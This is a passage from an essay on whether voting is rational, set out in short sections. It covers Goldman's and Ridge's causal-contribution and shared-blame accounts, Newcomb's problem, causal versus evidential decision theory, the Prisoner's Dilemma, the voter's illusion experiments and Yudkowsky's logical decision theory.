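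Meehl seems to have been wrong about some unselfish voters. A well-informed person in a close state who cares about her fellow citizens has a good reason to vote, based only on what her one ballot might do. That reason also supports the warning about thrown-away votes. If she votes because her vote for a major-party candidate is worth $450 to the public, she gives up that benefit by voting for someone who can't win. Meehl's argument is stronger in California, where the expected benefit of a vote may not cover the cost of casting it.

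### Causing a result without deciding it

In *Why Citizens Should Vote* (1999), the philosopher Alvin Goldman looks for a reason to vote that would also apply in California. He quotes Meehl's favoured rationale, an obligation to take part in elections because "unless people do, the system won't work". He offers an alternative, that a vote can help cause a result without deciding it. When a firing squad shoots a man, each soldier can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, but it would be perverse to conclude that none of them killed him.

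Goldman adapts an account of causation by the philosopher J. L. Mackie. Suppose a candidate wins by 60 votes to 40 in a town of 100 people. Any 51 of the winning votes would have been enough to elect him, whatever the other 49 people did. Each of the 60 voters belongs to many such groups of 51, and each group would be one vote short without her. In this sense every winning vote contributes to the victory, and votes for the other side work against it. A person who votes for the better candidate therefore earns some credit if he wins. If he loses, she avoids the blame that falls on those who could have voted for him but stayed at home.

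The 2015 blog post *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* accepts that votes contribute in this way but doubts that it matters morally. The doubt seems right. If Anna's candidate is going to win California by three million votes, her ballot makes her one of the causes of the win but benefits nobody. She would do more good by spending the hour driving a neighbour to hospital. Goldman suggests in a note that being a partial cause of a good result could itself be an outcome that voters value. People who value it enough would then have a reason to vote, but that reason looks like concern for their own moral record. Ridge considers this charge of narcissism and doesn't think it is decisive, since a voter's reason could be to avoid complicity in something bad.

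### Ridge's answer to Meehl's challenge

Ridge uses Goldman's theory to answer Meehl's challenge, the choice between staying at home and voting for the best candidate. He finds that most other theories of voting do not answer it. If people vote to express their values, for example, voting for a second choice is like cheering for a team they want to lose.

He first revises the theory, following Carolina Sartorio, who argues that a part of a cause need not be a cause. If a man sits still while everyone else applauds, his failure to clap may cause offence. Not clapping consists of not moving his left hand and not moving his right, but it would be odd to say that the stillness of his left hand offended anyone. Similarly, the voters together may cause a victory although no single voter does. Each voter is responsible because she knowingly takes part in the group action that caused the victory.

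Ridge's example has three candidates, Horrible, Acceptable and Great. Horrible wins with 10 million votes, Acceptable gets 9 million, and Great, who never had a chance, gets 2 million. Ken voted for Great. If Great's supporters had all switched to Acceptable, Horrible would have lost, so they share the blame for his win. But Acceptable's supporters could also have beaten Horrible by switching to Great. If every member of a group is fully responsible for what the group does, Ken is no worse than Acceptable's supporters, and Meehl's challenge stands.

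Ridge's solution is to divide the blame. Each of Great's supporters bears one two-millionth of the blame for not electing Acceptable, and each of Acceptable's supporters bears one nine-millionth of the blame for not electing Great. Ridge concludes that Ken is eight or nine times more to blame than a supporter of Acceptable, though the ratio between these shares is only four and a half.

The gap shrinks further when some people abstain. Ridge adds 14 million abstainers, who share the blame for both failures. Excluding Horrible's own voters, 16 million people could now have elected Acceptable and 23 million could have elected Great. Ken's share of the blame is one 16-millionth and an Acceptable supporter's is one 23-millionth, so Ken is only about 1.4 times as blameworthy.

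Ken's reason to switch is therefore very small, because the two shares differ by only about one 53-millionth of the blame for Horrible's victory. Ridge holds that citizens may ignore a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding an election, so he needs to explain why they shouldn't ignore this difference too. If he replies that a tiny share of something terrible is still serious, Parfit can say the same about a tiny chance of preventing it, and then Ken has a reason to vote for Acceptable without any theory of shared blame.

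It is also doubtful that blame divides in this way. Ridge describes several hundred sunbathers who ignore a man being crushed under a heavy object, although any ten of them could have saved him. Each of them seems badly to blame, and doubling the number of sunbathers wouldn't halve each one's blame. People don't usually divide the blame for a firing squad either, and that was the example that made Goldman's theory attractive. Ridge accepts that blame doesn't divide for deliberate wrongdoing, because murderers could otherwise dilute their guilt by recruiting accomplices. He thinks that misguided voters are more like negligent people, and that the law sometimes divides liability for negligence, but the sunbathers didn't intend to kill anyone either.

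Ridge presents his defence as modest and conditional. He allows that a vote for Great may be right if the main candidates are about equally bad, or if a large vote for Great would send the big parties a useful message. The defence still doesn't defeat Meehl's challenge, because the blame depends on what 2 million people could have done together, and Ken controls only one vote. If he switches to Acceptable and the others don't, Horrible still wins.

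## Voting as evidence of what others do, 1979 to 2026

Ken's choice may still tell him something about Great's other supporters. He has a lot in common with them, so if he finds a reason to switch to Acceptable, many of them have probably found it too. He can't make them switch, but some philosophers think he should take into account what his choice suggests about theirs. They usually explain why with a puzzle about two boxes.

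### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers call the puzzle Newcomb's problem, and Robert Nozick made it famous in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. A player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before the player chooses, a predictor that is nearly always right forecasts the choice. The predictor puts $1 million in the opaque box if it expects the player to take only that box, and otherwise leaves the box empty.

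Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act that would bring about the best expected results. The player's choice can't change what is already in the box. If q is the probability that the million is there, taking one box has an expected value of q × $1,000,000, and taking both adds $1,000. So the player should take both, whatever q is.

Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act that is the best evidence of good results. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, a player who takes only the opaque box can expect $990,000, while a player who takes both can expect $11,000 (1 per cent of $1 million, plus $1,000). On this view, the player should therefore take only the opaque box, which philosophers call one-boxing.

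Both theories take each way W that the world might turn out, multiply its value V(W) by a probability, and add up the results. In the notation of *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* (2024), a paper in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, the expected value of an act A is

Σ V(W) × P(W | A)

in the evidential theory and

Σ V(W) × P(A □→ W)

in the causal one. P(W | A) is the probability of W given that the person does A. P(A □→ W) is the probability that W would come about if the person did A. The two usually agree, but they can come apart when an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause.

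One-boxers end up richer, and Ahmed (2014), in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, counts this in favour of the evidential theory. Weirich (2015), in a review of the same title, gives the usual reply that the game rewards irrational people. A player who knew about the game in advance might sensibly make himself a one-boxer, but once the predictor has filled the opaque box, he gives up $1,000 for nothing by leaving the other box behind.

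Ahmed also gives an example without a predictor. Alice, who believes that the past determines what she does, chooses between two bets on the proposition that the past was such as to make her take the second bet. The first bet wins her $10 if the proposition is true and loses her $1 if it is false. The second wins her $1 if it is true and loses her $10 if it is false. Causal decision theory favours the first bet because it is better by $9 whether the proposition is true or false. But if she takes the first bet, the proposition is false and she loses $1. If she takes the second, it is true and she wins $1. A causal theorist can answer that, given the actual past, the second bet would have lost her $10. That isn't much comfort, since she knew that anyone in her position who took the first bet would lose it.

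### Two prisoners who think alike

Nobody plays Newcomb's game in real life, but people often face a Prisoner's Dilemma. In it, each of two people does better by betraying the other, although both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the two problems are the same. In his version, each prisoner gets $1,000 for betraying the other, and $1 million if the other stays silent.

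| One prisoner's payoff | The other stays silent | The other betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Betrays | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A prisoner gets $1,000 more by betraying, whatever the other prisoner does, just as a player in Newcomb's problem gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. The other prisoner's choice replaces the prediction in determining whether the first prisoner gets the $1 million. If the two think alike, their choices will tend to match.

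Let c be the probability that they make the same choice. For an evidential decision theorist, staying silent is worth c × $1,000,000, and betraying is worth c × $1,000 + (1 − c) × $1,001,000. Staying silent is better if 2,000,000c > 1,001,000, that is, if

c > 0.5005.

The prisoners' choices need to match only slightly more than half the time. Lewis's general formula for the threshold is (1 + r)/2, where r is the smaller prize divided by the larger. This means one prisoner's silence has to raise the probability of the other's silence by more than a tenth of a percentage point, because a thousandth of $1 million is $1,000, the smaller prize.

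Lewis himself thought it rational to betray, however alike the prisoners are. Leslie, in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), thinks Lewis should have followed his own argument further. Leslie imagines a perfectly symmetrical universe in which a double copies his every move. Throwing a stone at a bird doesn't cause his double to throw one, but he can be certain that the double does. He then replaces the double with a computer replica that matches him 92 per cent of the time, and still thinks it would be foolish to betray it. With prizes this unequal, he would stay silent even if the replica failed to match him 49 per cent of the time. It is hard to say how poor a copy can be before the argument stops working, and voters are very poor copies of each other.

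The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had defended a similar idea in 1983 under the name superrationality. He argued that reasoners who know they think alike should each choose as if choosing for all of them. Two such prisoners know they will reach the same answer, so they are choosing only between $1 million each and $1,000 each. Hofstadter's version assumes that the reasoners are closely alike, whereas Lewis's threshold requires hardly any similarity.

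Evidential cooperation extends the idea to agents whom one cannot influence or meet. If the universe is big enough to contain near-duplicates of a voter, her choice is evidence of what they do in their own elections. In a country made up entirely of her duplicates, democracy would collapse if she were the sort of person who abstains, although such a country would need only one voter because everyone would agree on the best candidate. However, evidence about her duplicates elsewhere gives her little reason to think that her candidate will win at home.

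### What one vote is evidence of

Robert Grafstein applied evidential decision theory to turnout in a 1991 article in the *American Journal of Political Science*. Wikisum's *Grafstein*, a set of notes by graduate students, says he compared voting to trying to intercept a colleague on the way to work. A man with tastes similar to his colleague's can ask himself which route he would take. Similarly, a member of a political group who decides to vote has reason to think that other members will vote too, and the group is large enough to affect the result. Grafstein offered a formal proof that these premises lead to turnout at about the level seen in real elections. Ahmed's book also argues briefly that evidential decision theory can justify voting in a national election.

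For an evidential decision theorist, voting is worth P(win | I vote) × B − C, and abstaining is worth P(win | I abstain) × B. The rule is therefore to vote if

[P(win | I vote) − P(win | I abstain)] × B > C.

The difference in brackets can be much larger than the pivotal probability p, which is all it would be in the old calculus, where a vote is no evidence of how others vote. With a benefit of $1,000 and a cost of $10, a selfish voter needs a difference of just over one percentage point to justify voting. If the difference were only the average pivotal probability in 2008, the same voter would need a benefit of $600 million.

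One person's decision whether to vote can in theory change her estimate of her candidate's chance of winning by a percentage point, though that is a large change. Suppose Anna doesn't know whether people like her across the country are enthusiastic this year. In an enthusiastic year, 70 per cent of them vote and her candidate has a 60 per cent chance of winning. In a dull year, 60 per cent of them vote and the chance is 40 per cent. Anna thinks the two equally probable, and she is as likely to vote as anyone else in the group. If she votes, the probability that it is an enthusiastic year rises to about 54 per cent, and if she abstains it falls to about 43 per cent. Her candidate's chance is then 50.8 per cent if she votes and 48.6 per cent if she doesn't. The 2.2-point difference is worth $22 to her, even if the post office loses her ballot, so she should vote.

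The result depends heavily on the numbers. If turnout in a dull year were 68 per cent instead of 60, with everything else unchanged, her vote would be worth less than $5.

*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* uses this kind of reasoning to defend voting in safe states. Its example is New Jersey in 2020, where *The Economist* gave the leading candidate well over a 99 per cent chance of winning. A voter there has almost no chance of deciding the outcome, but her choice may be correlated with those of similar people in close states. As evidence of this correlation, the paper cites the well-known links between voting and sex, race, education and where people live.

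Those links are weaker support than they seem, because two people can be very similar without either one's choice giving new information about the other's. Anna already knows that most college-educated women in cities vote for Democrats, so voting for one herself teaches her nothing about that pattern. Her vote is evidence only about things she doesn't yet know, such as how many of these women will turn out this time.

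The argument also gives no such reason to vote for a candidate who is polling at 1 per cent. Suppose 10 million people vote and 100,000 of them support him. Even if Anna's vote proved that extra turnout had doubled his support, he would still get less than 2 per cent. Her vote makes almost no difference to the probability that he wins, so multiplying that difference by $1,000 gives her practically nothing. She could have a reason to vote for him if many more people preferred him and were deserting him only because they thought he couldn't win. Her vote might then be evidence that they were coming back, and her group would be much larger than the 1 per cent who support him in the polls.

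Ken may even have a reason to switch. Acceptable needs more than a million of Great's 2 million supporters to beat Horrible. If Ken's switching makes it slightly more likely that a million others switch, that counts in favour of switching, and marking a different name takes no extra effort.

### The voter's illusion

Some people do seem to reason like this. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) gave 315 undergraduates one of two theories about what decides elections. According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, the students imagined that they supported Party A in a country with two parties, each with 4 million supporters, and 4 million independents. One group read that the parties' supporters would turn out at equal rates and the independents would decide the result. The other read that the independents would split evenly, so the party that got more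 of its supporters to the polls would win.

One ballot had the same causal effect under both theories. But students who had read that the parties' supporters would decide the election were more likely to say they would vote, and more inclined to think that their decision would affect other supporters of Party A. Quattrone and Tversky called this the voter's illusion. They returned to the rationality of voting in *Contrasting Rational and Psychological Analyses of Political Choice* (1988), which cites Meehl's article.

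The experiment describes how people reason but doesn't show that they reason well. It also measured what students said about an imaginary election, and saying that one would vote takes no effort. The belief that one's own vote affects other supporters is a mistake under both causal and evidential decision theory, since the evidential argument requires only a correlation.

A companion experiment makes the reasoning look worse. Quattrone and Tversky had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. They told some that people who live long tolerate the cold better after exercise, and told others the opposite. Each group's tolerance changed in the direction it had been told went with a long life. But keeping an arm in cold water doesn't make anyone healthier, and if people do it to get good news, they learn nothing about how long they will live.

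A person's own choice can still be evidence about other people. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* cites findings that people estimate how common a response is more accurately when they are also asked how they would respond. These findings support Anna's inference from her own behaviour to other people's, but they don't show that the inference still holds when she votes in order to gain that evidence.

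### Opponents, polls and reluctant voters

Whatever brings Anna to the polls may also bring out her opponents. A promise to redistribute income, for example, attracts some people and alarms others. If turnout rises equally on both sides, her vote is as much bad news as good, and her only remaining reason to vote is the tiny chance of casting the deciding ballot. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* replies that the two sides are unlikely to cancel out exactly, but partial cancellation can be enough to make voting not worthwhile. In the example above, Anna's $22 drops below the $10 cost of voting if her opponents cancel a little over half of it. The paper accepts that a person's vote could sometimes even be bad news on balance, and under the evidential theory she should then stay at home.

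Polls raise a different problem, because Anna may already have learned from them what she would learn from her own vote. Suppose they make her 95 per cent sure that it is an enthusiastic year. Voting then changes her candidate's chance by less than half a percentage point, which is worth about $4.50. The paper answers that the result in swing states is often uncertain despite all the polling, and that polls can also show that other voters are weighing the same considerations as she is. The first answer is right about close elections. The second shows that Anna resembles other voters, but her vote gives her new evidence only if she is still unsure what they will do.

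If Anna notices that she is eager to vote, her eagerness is already evidence that similar people are eager, and voting may add no further evidence. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence, and some use it to argue that even an evidential decision theorist should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

The difficulty is greater if she wakes up wanting to stay at home. One objection to Grafstein, in Wikisum's notes, is that someone who votes against his own inclination has no reason to expect others to do the same. Grafstein acknowledged that people can act out of character, but held that a rational agent can't expect to do so, because nobody changes type by an act of will. This seems to strengthen the objection. Reluctant voters most need an argument for voting, and if the argument persuades one of them, her vote is evidence mainly about other reluctant people who have heard it.

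The 2012 blog post *The One-Boxer Argument for Voting* concludes that almost nobody can use this kind of reasoning to justify voting, because a voter would need good reason to believe that she is a reliable indicator of the result, and half the country votes for the loser. This requirement is too strict, since Anna needs only a difference of about one percentage point. The post's best candidate is a well-informed but lazy partisan, who can reason that if even he is motivated enough to vote, his side will probably win. That may be a good inference if he is getting up for his usual reasons, but if he gets up in order to have the evidence, his getting up is no longer evidence that his side will win.

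The theory can also imply that someone should vote for the worse candidate. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* describes an undecided voter who chooses more or less at random and has always picked the loser. Her vote for the worse candidate is evidence that the better one will win. The paper describes this result as odd but unsurprising, and notes that it can't hold for most people. If one person in a group of ten always does the opposite of the other nine, each of those nine agrees with eight others.

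A record like hers would probably be luck. If 100 million people chose by tossing a coin, nearly 100,000 of them would pick the loser ten times in a row, and their next votes would be no evidence of how others would vote. But if the correlation were real, the evidential theory would have her vote for the candidate she wants to lose because of what her vote indicated about other people, which is a good reason to doubt the theory.

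### Choosing for a whole group

In *'Rationality' of voting in elections*, an Alignment Forum article, Yudkowsky defends voting with a third theory, which he calls logical decision theory. On this view, a person's decision also settles what others choose when they decide in the same way. She should therefore choose as if she were choosing for everyone who decides in a sufficiently similar way, and weigh the combined burden of their voting against what their votes would achieve together.

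Yudkowsky imagines an election in which Kodos gets 50,833 votes and Kang gets 50,220. If 1,000 Kang supporters stayed home for the same reasons, they could have elected him by 387 votes. If only 500 did, he would have lost by 113 votes even with their support, and they would have been right to stay home.

Yudkowsky thinks the evidential theory gives voting too little weight. By election day a voter has seen how people like her voted in the past, and perhaps a friend has mentioned voting that morning, so her own vote tells her little more about how others will vote. He compares this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. An evidential decision theorist who can see the million takes both boxes, because leaving the $1,000 would tell her nothing more about whether the million is there. In logical decision theory, the voter's decision is still connected to other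 voters' decisions despite what she has seen, because they all come from the same way of reasoning.

This avoids the difficulty with polls, but it still requires deciding who belongs to the group. No two people reason exactly alike, and Yudkowsky says logical decision theorists haven't settled how to deal with this. He suggests that a voter's decision to turn out might be correlated with the decisions of a large group, and her choice of candidate with the choices of a smaller one. If the large group includes supporters of both candidates, its members may turn out and cancel each other's votes.

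Very few voters have heard of logical decision theory. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that those who have are too few to affect an election and should stay at home until the theory is better known. Alternatively, the theory may only remove an objection to voting, so that they can vote for the same ordinary reasons as millions of other people. They would then belong to a much larger group, but this applies only to those who already had an ordinary reason to vote.
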